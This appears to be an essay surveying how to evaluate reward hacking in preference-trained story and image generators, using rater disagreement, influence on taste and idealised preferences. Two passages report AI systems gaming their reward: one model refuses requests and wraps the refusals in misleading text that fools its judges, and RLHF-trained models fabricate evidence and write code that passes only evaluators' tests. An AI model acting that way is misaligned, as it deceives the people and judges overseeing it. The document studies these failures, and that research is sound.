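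Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how badly a bias shared by the judges can distort the test's results. They repeated the gold-model experiment with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, the usual gap between its scores and the gold judge's appeared. When the training judge had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gap did not appear, and the trained models earned very high gold scores. One of them, a small model, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of the creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

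The model passed the held-out test even though it had learned to refuse requests and surround the refusals with text that misled the judges. The gold judge and the benchmark's judge both came from OpenAI, which may partly explain why the same trick worked on both. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the responses.

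## Testing with readers and viewers who disagree

A panel usually gives one verdict, by majority or average, which hides how much its members disagree. In matters of taste, that disagreement is useful evidence, because the ratings of people with different tastes can supply the list of admissible standards that the unanimity test requires.

### Collecting the ratings

The evaluator gives the base policy and the trained policy the same prompts and shuffles the outputs so that nobody can tell which policy produced which output. Several people rate each output, and each person rates many. The evaluator shows people some of the same outputs again a few days later to measure how much their ratings of the same output vary. The evaluator then sorts the raters into groups with similar tastes and compares each group's average ratings for the two policies.

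Suppose 100 people rate an image from 1 to 10, and their ratings have a mean of 6 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 7. Perhaps 60 of them usually rate it about 8 and the other 40 about 3, with each person's rating varying a little from day to day. The difference between the two groups then contributes 0.6 × (8 − 6)² + 0.4 × (3 − 6)² = 6 to the variance, and the daily variation contributes the remaining 1. Or perhaps all 100 have the same taste, and each person's rating varies around 6 with a variance of 7.

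Repeated ratings distinguish these cases. The average squared difference between a person's two ratings is twice the day-to-day variance in their ratings, so it would be 2 if there were two settled groups and 14 if there were only noise.

The evaluator should group the raters by how they rated other images, before showing them any from the trained model. Grouping them by whether they liked the trained model's images would always produce one group that gained and another that lost, even if the ratings were random.

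### What a rating contains

Some people give a rating without having any preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to sort ratings into four kinds. A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artefact* results from a badly designed task or a careless reading of it. A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, which tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings of the question.

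They looked for these kinds in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where one person's ratings of identical replies to identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57 per cent of these cases as non-attitudes, 32 per cent as constructed preferences and 9 per cent as artefacts. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The percentages apply only to these inconsistent ratings. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

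Constructed preferences are probably common in matters of taste, since a viewer may like an unfamiliar image for its colours on Monday and dislike it for its composition on Friday. Such ratings still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one output over another in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train on it.

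Discarding inconsistent raters to clean the data can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half, so the filter raised the average score.

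This finding is about harm, and taste ratings might change more or less often, but the same kind of bias could arise. If people who enjoy strange images also change their minds more, filtering for consistency would remove many of them, and the remaining viewers would agree more than the whole audience does. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the verdict with and without the inconsistent raters.

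Consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently. One viewer may take "the better image" to mean the more beautiful one, and another the one closer to the prompt. Each will repeat their own answers next week, so their disagreement will look like a settled difference of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or analysing statistically how different groups use the same criterion. For images, it would also help to ask about beauty and fidelity to the prompt separately.

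Whether a settled difference counts as an error depends on why the developers consulted people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority over what the outputs should be. Someone who dislikes what the designers like extends their judgement poorly, and may give unreliable evidence if there is a fact to report. But if raters have authority, that person's rating is a dissenting vote rather than an error. Using people's ratings as the list of standards in the unanimity test gives raters this authority.

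### Sixty viewers against forty

Suppose an image generator makes half its pictures bold and half quiet, and 100 viewers rate them. Sixty viewers give bold pictures 8 and quiet ones 2. The other 40 give bold pictures 3 and quiet ones 7. Both groups therefore start with an average rating of 5.

The developers now train the generator on the mean rating. If *q* is the share of bold pictures, the mean is

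0.6 × (2 + 6*q*) + 0.4 × (7 − 4*q*) = 4 + 2*q*.

This rises with *q*, so training continues until every picture is bold. The group of 60 moves from 5 to 8, the group of 40 falls from 5 to 3, and the mean rises from 5 to 6.

Suppose a different training run exploits a blind spot in the reward model and fills the pictures with distorted hands. Ratings fall to 4 in the group of 60 and to 3 in the group of 40, and the overall mean falls to 3.6.

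The table compares the verdicts on these outcomes and two others. The proxy reward has risen in every case.

| New ratings (60 viewers, 40 viewers) | Mean | By the mean | By the majority | By the unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3 | 6 | Better | Better | Difference of taste |
| 4, 9 | 6 | Better | Worse | Difference of taste |
| 5.5, 1 | 3.7 | Worse | Better | Difference of taste |
| 4, 3 | 3.6 | Worse | Worse | Hack |

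The mean lets one group's gain offset another's loss, which assumes that a point is worth the same on every viewer's scale. A majority vote avoids that assumption but doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. A change that lowered 40 people's ratings from 5 to 1 and raised everyone else's by half a point would pass.

Under the unanimity test, that change is not a hack either, though this doesn't make it a good change. The 40 viewers have a serious complaint about whose taste the developers chose to serve, but the 60 would not share it. Both groups would complain about the distorted hands, and the developers could not defend that result by pointing to either group.

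### Faults in generated images

Image generators are a good test of whether real cases divide in this way, because developers often train them on predictions of which images people will like. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro in four ways. The first run used HPS, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The second rewarded images for containing the requested objects, the third used a model that checks whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined the first two rewards. All four runs produced images with structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

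Hong and colleagues then used human labels to build 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one sound image for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is little better than guessing. A widely used aesthetic predictor scored the faulty image higher in 118 pairs. ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models they tried, scored the sound image higher in 133 pairs and gave both images the same score in 7.

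They also built a detector by having a program repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a vision-language model. The detector picked the sound image in 161 pairs. The final instructions tell the model to ignore "deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements". A third arm can be a mistake in a family portrait but intentional in a surrealist one, so even a detector of obvious faults has to account for what the user wanted.

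A fault that nobody wants can also appear in an image that some people prefer overall. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score images from the larger version of Janus-Pro for beauty and realism, on scales from 0 to 1. Training on HPS raised beauty from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. When they added the fault detector to the reward, realism rose to 0.66 and beauty fell to 0.58, still slightly above its starting score. A viewer who cares mostly about vivid colour might therefore prefer the generator trained on HPS alone, even with its duplicated limbs. An evaluator should ask viewers about particular faults as well as whole images, because viewers may rate an image highly for its colours even if they dislike how the hands look.

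### Drifts in style

A drift in style is harder to condemn, because an image can be well made in the new style. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on their own reward model and held out another, PickScore, for evaluation. The two scores rose together at first, but PickScore's later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people when the prompt mentioned none, and drifting towards animation and illustration when the prompt did not ask for a realistic image. Liu and colleagues call both changes reward hacking, based on their own inspection of the images.

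Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, saw a drift in the opposite direction. Most of them work for Arena, which runs a website where people vote between images from two models without knowing which model made which. They trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, then used it, along with rewards for following the prompt, to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. In 205 of the resulting model's failures, they repeatedly found garbled text that the prompt had not requested and photorealism where the prompt had requested something else. For example, when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model complied but the trained model drifted towards photorealism.

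Ban and colleagues object to photorealism only when it conflicts with the prompt, so their complaint doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Liu and colleagues, however, object to animation where the prompt left the style open. A viewer who enjoys animation could reply that the picture follows the prompt and looks better animated.

Adding people to a picture raises the same question. Ban and colleagues say that putting a woman or flowers into an Impressionist picture of a country road is a legitimate creative choice. As with the galactic stories, the habit of adding such things can be a fault even if each picture is fine.

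An experiment by Ban and colleagues shows why the prompt matters. They cancelled the preference reward for images that a detector flagged for text or photorealism. The trained model beat the base model in 55.9 per cent of comparisons by a model judge when the penalty applied regardless of the prompt, and in 63.5 per cent when it applied only where the feature conflicted with the prompt. But this restriction made almost no difference when they used PickScore instead of their own reward model.

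#### Is the drift anybody's taste?

A drift may come from the taste of the people whose votes trained the reward model, or from the reward model itself. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a way to tell the difference. They trained the same generator with two reward models, HPSv3 (a later version of HPS) and DiT-Reward, which had learned from the same mixture of human preferences. With HPSv3, the images became too saturated and too high in contrast. With DiT-Reward, the images kept their structure better but could end up with muted colours and out-of-place faces.

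If the raters had wanted ever more saturated images, both reward models should have learned this from their votes. At least part of the drift therefore seems to come from how each reward model works, as Yang and colleagues also conclude. Developers could check for this by training with two different reward models built from the same votes and distrusting any change that appears with only one, though a change that appears with both could still be a shared error.

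Scores from model judges also conflicted on whether the generator trained on HPSv3 had improved. Averaged over 18 points in training, GPT-5 gave its images 7.18 out of 10, compared with 7.29 for the base model. Gemini-3-Flash gave them 6.61, compared with 6.53. Both differences are small, but an evaluator who accepted only these two judges as standards would have to call the change a difference of taste.

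#### What people's votes show

If faults and styles differ in the way the 60/40 example suggests, every group of viewers should give lower scores for the distorted hands, but the groups should disagree about the animation. The human evaluations are consistent with this but don't test it.

Before Ban and colleagues added any penalty for photorealism or garbled text, training raised FLUX.2-dev's score in live votes on Arena from 1132.8 to 1190.3. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 57.5 points means that voters would choose the trained model over the base model about 58 per cent of the time. The trained model pleased more voters overall despite its drift towards photorealism. But training had also rewarded it for following prompts, so the votes do not show that people liked the drift. The remaining 42 per cent of votes could come from a group that consistently prefers the base model,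 or from people who would vote differently on another day.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, asked ten annotators to compare images for 300 prompts. The annotators preferred images from a generator trained with the paper's method over the base model's images in 76 per cent of comparisons, and over images from a generator trained on HPS alone in 74 per cent. These averages would be about the same whether each annotator preferred the new method's images roughly three-quarters of the time, or seven or eight annotators always preferred them and the rest never did.

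Ba and colleagues also introduced a measure that resembles the unanimity test, but it uses reward models instead of people and compares single images instead of policies. The *joint collapse rate* is the share of images that score lower than the base model's on every reward model. After training on HPS alone, 88.3 per cent of images scored higher on HPS than the base model's, but only 8.0 per cent scored higher on all four reward models, and 3.1 per cent scored lower on all four. The remaining 89 per cent had mixed results. If viewers' tastes vary as much as these reward models' scores do, viewers will rarely agree unanimously about a single image, and evaluators will have to rely on averages over many images from each policy.

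### When agreement is a shared bias

People can agree because they share a bias, or because someone selected them for agreeing. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, point out that both may have happened with HPSv3. About 89 per cent of its annotators were aged 18 to 40, and to qualify they had to reach 80 per cent agreement with professional artists. Its developers then trained it only on pairs of images where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95 per cent. Guo and colleagues object that this discards the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes.

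To test such reward models on unusual requests, they used a model to rewrite 300 ordinary image captions as requests for features that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. One prompt was for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that fitted this description and 11.56 to a polished image that did not. It also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15.

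Guo and colleagues do not consider this a technical failure, since the reward models do what their developers trained them to do. They object that the target is an "imaginary, abstract person" with average preferences rather than an actual user. A unanimity test that used several such reward models might classify a generator as reward hacking because it had learned to paint like Munch.

Using people instead of reward models doesn't remove the problem. Guo and colleagues note that the public at first rejected Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art. Nearly all viewers surveyed at the time might have disliked paintings that museums now treasure.

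How strongly current viewers' agreement supports a claim depends on the claim. If a company wants to please its present users and all of them dislike the new images, training has failed by that standard, even if people might admire the images in fifty years. But if the evaluator claims that the images are bad in themselves, agreement among current viewers is weaker support, and a follower of Hume would ask whether those viewers are practiced and unprejudiced enough to judge.

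Agreement is more convincing when the evaluator has looked for people likely to disagree. For images, these people could include painters who use ugliness deliberately, older viewers and people from several countries. If they also prefer the base model's pictures, a shared bias is a less plausible explanation, though it can never be ruled out.

### When one person disagrees with everyone

The opposite problem is that one unusual rater can block every charge of reward hacking, even if the other 99 readers think a model's stories have got worse.

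Some viewers will seem to disagree only because their ratings are noisy. Suppose training lowers every viewer's opinion by 1 point, and single ratings are normally distributed around each viewer's opinion with a variance of 1. If each viewer rates one image from each model, about 24 in 100 will seem to prefer the trained model. With ten images from each model, about 1 in 100 will, and with 25, about 1 in 5,000. An evaluator who finds fault with a model only when every viewer rates it worse therefore needs many ratings from each viewer, or almost any model will pass because of random variation.

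Collecting more ratings won't remove a sincere dissenter. One solution is to use each group's average as a standard, as in the 60/40 example, so that an eccentric person only slightly affects one average. Another is to relax the threshold and call a change a hack if it is worse for at least 95 per cent of people.

Both solutions require deciding whose taste can clear a model of reward hacking. With a 95 per cent threshold, a taste that only 3 per cent of people share can no longer clear it. If those people are the intended audience, because the company is selling space epics to people who love them, the threshold is a mistake. The critic and the developer should agree on the groups and the threshold before training, as they would with any list of standards. The evaluator should also publish the numbers behind the verdict, since "worse for 99 readers out of 100" is more informative than "difference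 of taste".

### When outputs become alike

Ratings of single outputs can miss a loss of variety. In the example with bold and quiet pictures, suppose each viewer asks for four pictures and keeps the best one. With the base model, the chance that all four are in the style the viewer dislikes is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. On average, the kept pictures are worth about 7.63 to the group of 60 and 6.75 to the group of 40, for a mean of about 7.28. After training, every picture is bold, so the kept pictures are worth 8 and 3, for a mean of 6.

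Training has therefore raised the mean rating from 5 to 6 for the pictures the model makes, but lowered it from 7.28 to 6 for the pictures people keep. The group of 60 still gains a little, so the change would again count as a difference of taste under the unanimity test. But if people use the generator this way, the developers can no longer defend the change by saying that it helps viewers on average.

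Researchers have seen this narrowing by looking at generated images. In Yang and colleagues' study, the images from both training runs eventually converged on the styles that the reward models favoured, and faces and objects became rigid and front-facing. Hong and colleagues found that generators trained to include the right objects, or to match the prompt, made simpler and less varied scenes.

Counting the outputs in each style would make the comparison more precise. If *p* is each style's share of the outputs, the effective number of styles is 1/Σ*p*². This is 2 for an even split between bold and quiet pictures, about 1.22 for a split of 90 to 10, and 1 when every picture is bold. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a style, but can do so before training and apply the same definition to both models.

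A fall in this number is a fact about the outputs, but whether it is a loss depends on what people want. Some readers might be happy with a hundred stories in the same style. Researchers could find out by asking readers to choose between whole batches of stories.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Most reward models give each output a single score, so they can't distinguish an image that everyone rates 6 from one that 60 people rate 8 and 40 people rate 3. Several methods keep information about this disagreement. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each individual annotator would rate an output, and the developers choose which kinds of annotators make up the jury. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts a range of possible scores for each output. Both are part of pluralistic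 alignment, a wider effort to build systems that serve people with different values instead of a single average.

Ghafouri and colleagues support this work but think that it often assumes, without checking, that ratings are preferences. If scores vary widely only because bored annotators answered at random, a model of that range would represent a disagreement that does not exist, and developers might try to satisfy an imaginary minority. The repeated ratings that help an evaluator would help here too.

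To decide how to act on the disagreement once it is represented, researchers have turned to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that training a model differs from holding an election in ways that affect how the theory's results apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists methods that make the rule for combining people's choices explicit, but cautions that some of the work is at an early stage.

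One of these is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the bold-and-quiet example, the worst-off group does best when *q* is 1/2, which gives both groups an average rating of 5. This method would therefore leave the base model unchanged, while training on the mean would make every picture bold.

### Consequences for training

Neither rule does very well in the example, because both choose one mixture of styles for everyone. If viewers could tell the generator which style they wanted, the group of 60 would get pictures worth 8 to them and the group of 40 would get pictures worth 7, for a mean of 7.6, compared with at most 6 for any fixed mixture. This works only if the generator can still make quiet pictures, so developers who want to let users steer a model must also preserve its range of styles.

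Guo and colleagues recommend this approach. They accept that a generator can follow general taste by default, as long as it obeys a user who clearly asks for something else. Ban and colleagues' training method is a step towards this. A model first classifies each prompt by how strictly the user wants the generator to stick to it, and the method penalises additions only when the prompt is strict. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, they agreed with the model 89.5 per cent of the time about which were strict.

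How developers penalise known faults also affects the range of outputs. Ban and colleagues compared a bonus for avoiding the faults with a veto, which cancels the preference reward of any image with one of the faults but adds nothing for images without them. The trained model beat the base model in 63.5 per cent of comparisons with the veto and 52.6 per cent with the bonus. The bonus gives the generator another score to maximise, whereas the veto rules out the distorted hands and otherwise leaves the choice of style alone.

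Many users can't describe their taste, so a system may have to infer it from their past choices. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) uses two model judges to score a new image from 1 to 5 on how well its style matches the user's history, with a separate score for its content. This makes each user's taste the standard for that user's images. The paper also uses a general aesthetic predictor to check that personalisation has not made the images obviously worse. But for someone who collects deliberately ugly pictures, a lower aesthetic score could be a sign of success.

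A user's history also reflects what earlier systems offered. Guo and colleagues call it "reversed alignment" when people adapt to the collective taste built into a generator. If the 40 viewers in the example saw only bold pictures for a year, their ratings might rise from 3 to 6, and an evaluator who relied on the new ratings would conclude that nobody had lost anything.

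## Testing with what people would prefer without the system's influence

An evaluator can tell whether users have merely adapted to a generator's style only by knowing how they would have rated its pictures if it had not influenced their taste. A preference someone would have under other conditions is called a *counterfactual preference*, and some definitions of reward hacking depend on such preferences. Under these definitions, a model has hacked its reward if people approve of its outputs only because of something the model did to them, or if they would withdraw their approval under better conditions.

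The "other conditions" can be of at least three kinds. Suppose a model has learned to put a dying dog into most of its stories because its reward model scores such stories highly, and a reader in her second year with the model loves them. We could ask whether she would love them if she had never used the model, if she knew how often the dog appears and why, or if she had reread them, compared them with other writers' work and thought it over. The answers can differ. Newcomers might love the stories and informed readers might resent the dog, while someone who had thought about it for a month might decide that a well-written death is moving regardless of why the model included it.

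### A year with the model

Suppose a company picks 1,000 readers at random to spend a year with its trained model, which writes ornate prose, and leaves 1,000 comparable readers without it. Everyone then compares pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the plainer base model, without knowing which is which. Of the model's readers, 70 per cent prefer the ornate story, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Exposure therefore raised the preference for ornate prose by 35 percentage points, give or take about 4 for chance.

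At least half of the readers who approve of the ornate prose do so only because of the exposure. The share could be higher, because a year of ornate prose may also have put some people off. If 45 readers in 100 came to like it and 10 turned against it, the difference in approval would still be 35 points. The experiment can't distinguish this from a case where 35 came to like it and none turned against it, because nobody lives through the year both with the model and without it.

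The company also has to keep track of readers who stop using the model. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 liked ornate prose from the start, nobody changed their mind, and 500 of the other 650 left. Then 350 of the remaining 500, or 70 per cent, would prefer the ornate prose, although the model had not changed anyone's taste.

Even the control group has to read some ornate stories to judge them, so no verdict is entirely free of the model's influence. A follower of Hume would give the control group a week with the stories instead of an hour, so that they could practice and reread. But a week may be enough to start changing their taste, and no experiment can determine the point at which becoming familiar enough to judge fairly turns into being influenced.

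The trained model has got worse if the control group's taste defines the true reward R, because 65 per cent of that group prefer the base model, but it has got better if the exposed readers' taste defines R.

### Rewards that change with the person

Most methods of training models on human feedback assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their formal setting, the world is in some state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state *θ*, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as tastes, beliefs and emotions. When the model takes an action *a*, both can change, with probability

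T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so an action can be bad by a person's old taste and good by their new one. Carroll and colleagues call a setting *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

They define a policy as influencing someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states that person will pass through, compared with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. The company's control group is an attempt to observe what happens under the inaction policy.

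In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first doesn't want to see them. The first one is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth 100. A system that maximizes the total satisfaction Bob feels at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

A reader's taste in prose can change in the same way. Suppose she values a month of plain prose at 6 and a month of ornate prose at 2. After a month of ornate prose, her taste changes permanently, and she values ornate prose at 9 a month and plain prose at 3. Without the model, she would keep reading plain prose.

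Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. The table applies them to a year of this reader's life.

| Preferences that count | Prose she gets | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Ornate | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Ornate | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Hers at the start | Plain | Can lock in a taste, or lead to a result she comes to hate |
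| Those she would have had at each moment without the model | Plain | Gives up on improving her taste, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Plain | May rule out almost everything but inaction |
| Hers now, ignoring the future | Plain | Misses later costs, and can still reward influence |
| A taste that someone has singled out as correct | Depends on the taste | Someone has to justify the choice |
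| All those she could come to have, none of them worse served than under inaction | Plain | Often allows only inaction |

Ornate prose scores higher under the first row because one month at 2 and eleven at 9 add up to 101, compared with 72 for a year of plain prose. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning are closest to this row, since those systems count each click as it comes. They compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

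Relying on the person's initial preferences isn't always safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

Shortening the period over which a system collects reward does not remove the problem either. The change to ornate prose increases total reward only over three months or more, so a system that maximized reward over two months would leave this reader's taste alone. But some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward only in the short run. Clickbait raises engagement today and damages trust later, and a system that maximizes only short-term reward will not account for that damage.

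The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. This resembles the unanimity test, but it uses one person's possible tastes instead of different people's tastes, and it approves policies instead of condemning them. By the reader's original taste, a year of ornate prose is worth 24 and a year of plain prose 72. By her acquired taste, they are worth 108 and 36. The ornate model is therefore not unambiguously desirable, and if both tastes are admissible, it is not a hack either.

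An evaluator can call it a hack only by giving the original taste priority, and the numbers don't justify that. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. If the ornate prose were Milton's and the reader had previously read only thrillers, many people would say she had learned something.

### Approval that depends on a mistake

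A system can also win people's approval by misleading them about an output, and they might change their minds if they knew the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training can have this effect. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked.

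For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on general votes about chatbot replies or on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple ones.

| Task and reward | Change in people's approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general votes | +9.4 points | Rose from 46.7% to 70.2% |
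| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | Rose from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | Rose from 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The models had become better at inventing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently, and their programs were harder to read. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3 per cent of them.

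The reward models had learned from other people's verdicts, so the people who judged the answers to the questions were held-out judges. They were still misled, because the people who check the result can share a weakness with those who supply the training data. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

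The models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the problem persists. In the 2026 experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the model that learned to surround its refusals with misleading text had much the same effect on model judges.

Wen and colleagues could tell better outputs from more convincing ones because both tasks had right answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only that approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, which looks like progress. Nobody can sort stories into right and wrong beforehand, so an evaluator can't calculate how often readers accept a wrong one.

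The answer key for the questions came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. An evaluator could also let people judge stories without a time limit, and might find that hurried readers love the dying dog while unhurried readers don't. The passages settled who was right about the questions, but the evaluator would need some other reason to prefer the unhurried readers' taste in stories, especially if most of the audience reads in a hurry.

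Readers sometimes approve of a story because they are mistaken about a fact or don't know it. A reader may admire a shipwreck story as a true account when the model made it up, or praise an image as original when the model copied it from a published poem. Someone who enjoys one galactic story may not know that nearly all the others are galactic too. The evaluator can tell a random half of the readers the relevant fact and compare their verdicts with the other half's. If the informed readers approve less, some of the approval depended on not knowing the fact.

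Telling people how an output was made also influences them. Readers who hear that a machine wrote a story to raise its score might rate any story lower. Since that description could fit both models' stories, the evaluator should describe both models in the same neutral words and add only the facts that distinguish the trained one. The evaluator also has to decide which facts are relevant. Readers who learn that a poet wrote a sonnet for money may like it less, but that doesn't show they were wrong to admire it before.

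### What a person would want after reflection

What a reader would prefer after reflection could provide a standard that is still the reader's own but corrects for haste and ignorance. Philosophers have examined this idea mainly as an account of what is good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, thinks that no one kind of life is likely to suit everyone, and proposes that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning.

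Philosophers call this kind of view an ideal-adviser theory. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 explains that the ideal self has to be an adviser because its needs differ from those of the actual self. Someone who already knows when a film starts doesn't want to look up the time, but would advise their uninformed self to look it up.

David Enoch doubts that people who deny independent facts about value have any reason to appeal to idealised preferences instead of actual ones. A fresh battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, if a reader's preferences determine which story is better for her, it is unclear why improved preferences should count for more than the ones she has.

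Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, an experimenter might have them clean their palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps give the person a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like, without assuming that one flavour is right. An evaluator can do the same for stories by having people read whole stories when they are rested, varying the order, and giving them enough stories to notice each model's habits.

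This test works less well if the experience changes the person. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued that some choices require an adviser to compare very different lives from an independent perspective. Norlin's (1995) *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"* contrasts these choices with choosing ice cream, since eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. But a person choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled personality from which to prefer either. A year with the model changes a person more than eating ice cream does, but less than living a whole life one way or the other.

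Rosati also objected that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. If a person hates chocolate, an imaginary self's obsession with it gives them no reason to order chocolate pie. Norlin thinks Rosati's arguments count only against full information, and that she might accept an adviser who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also separates informed preferences from ideal ones, and argues that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim.

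Sobel himself had raised four objections to ideal advisers in 1994, which crazy88's post summarises:

- A person's outlook changes over time, so they have many ideal advisers, who may disagree.
- If some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser would have to live each one without remembering the others. Memories recovered all at once might not convey what each life was like.
- Going through this might drive the adviser mad.
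- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

In the case of stories, the last objection might apply to a reader so well read that every new story bores her. An evaluator would learn little from her boredom about which model an ordinary reader should use.

The post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament of versions of the person, drawn from different times and paths of development, who vote and make trades. It argues that this avoids the first three objections, though someone still has to select the members. An evaluator choosing which reflective selves to admit would face the same difficulty as one choosing which standards to admit in the unanimity test.

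#### How far to extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed setting a very powerful AI system's goal by extrapolating humanity's wishes. In its simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Almost everyone would agree that Fred wants box B.

Other cases extrapolate further from Fred as he is now. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation *short-distance* if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and *long-distance* if they would find it incomprehensible. He warns that people helping a friend should not go beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

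This gives an evaluator a workable limit. A reader who drops the galactic stories after seeing twenty in a row has made a short-distance change, which she can confirm herself. If an evaluator tells her that she would reject the ornate prose after ten years of study, that is a long-distance prediction, and she has good reason to ignore it.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether any one way of idealising a person has authority over the others. He imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist knows it would have this effect on him too. Before reading it, he would call it brainwashing, but afterwards he would say it had helped him see the truth. Anyone describing his ideal self has to decide whether that self has read the book.

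Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which procedure should define a person's ideal self, and finds problems with each. The first is to give the person full information. This may not be neutral, because the order in which they learn it may affect what they end up wanting. Information alone also doesn't tell them how to resolve conflicts between the things they want. The second is to use the procedure the person actually favours, much as Steiner would respect people's preferences about how others model them. But people may be undecided about this, or may later regret their choice. The third is to use the procedure the ideal self would favour, but this is circular, and almost any procedure could produce a self who approves of it.

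He concludes that people partly have to create their values through their choices and cannot simply discover them. He still finds reflection useful, because most ways of idealising someone may agree on some points. For example, none of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks. Likewise, a reader's ideal selves may all reject a page that repeats "galactic" four hundred times but disagree about long sentences.

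### Education and manipulation

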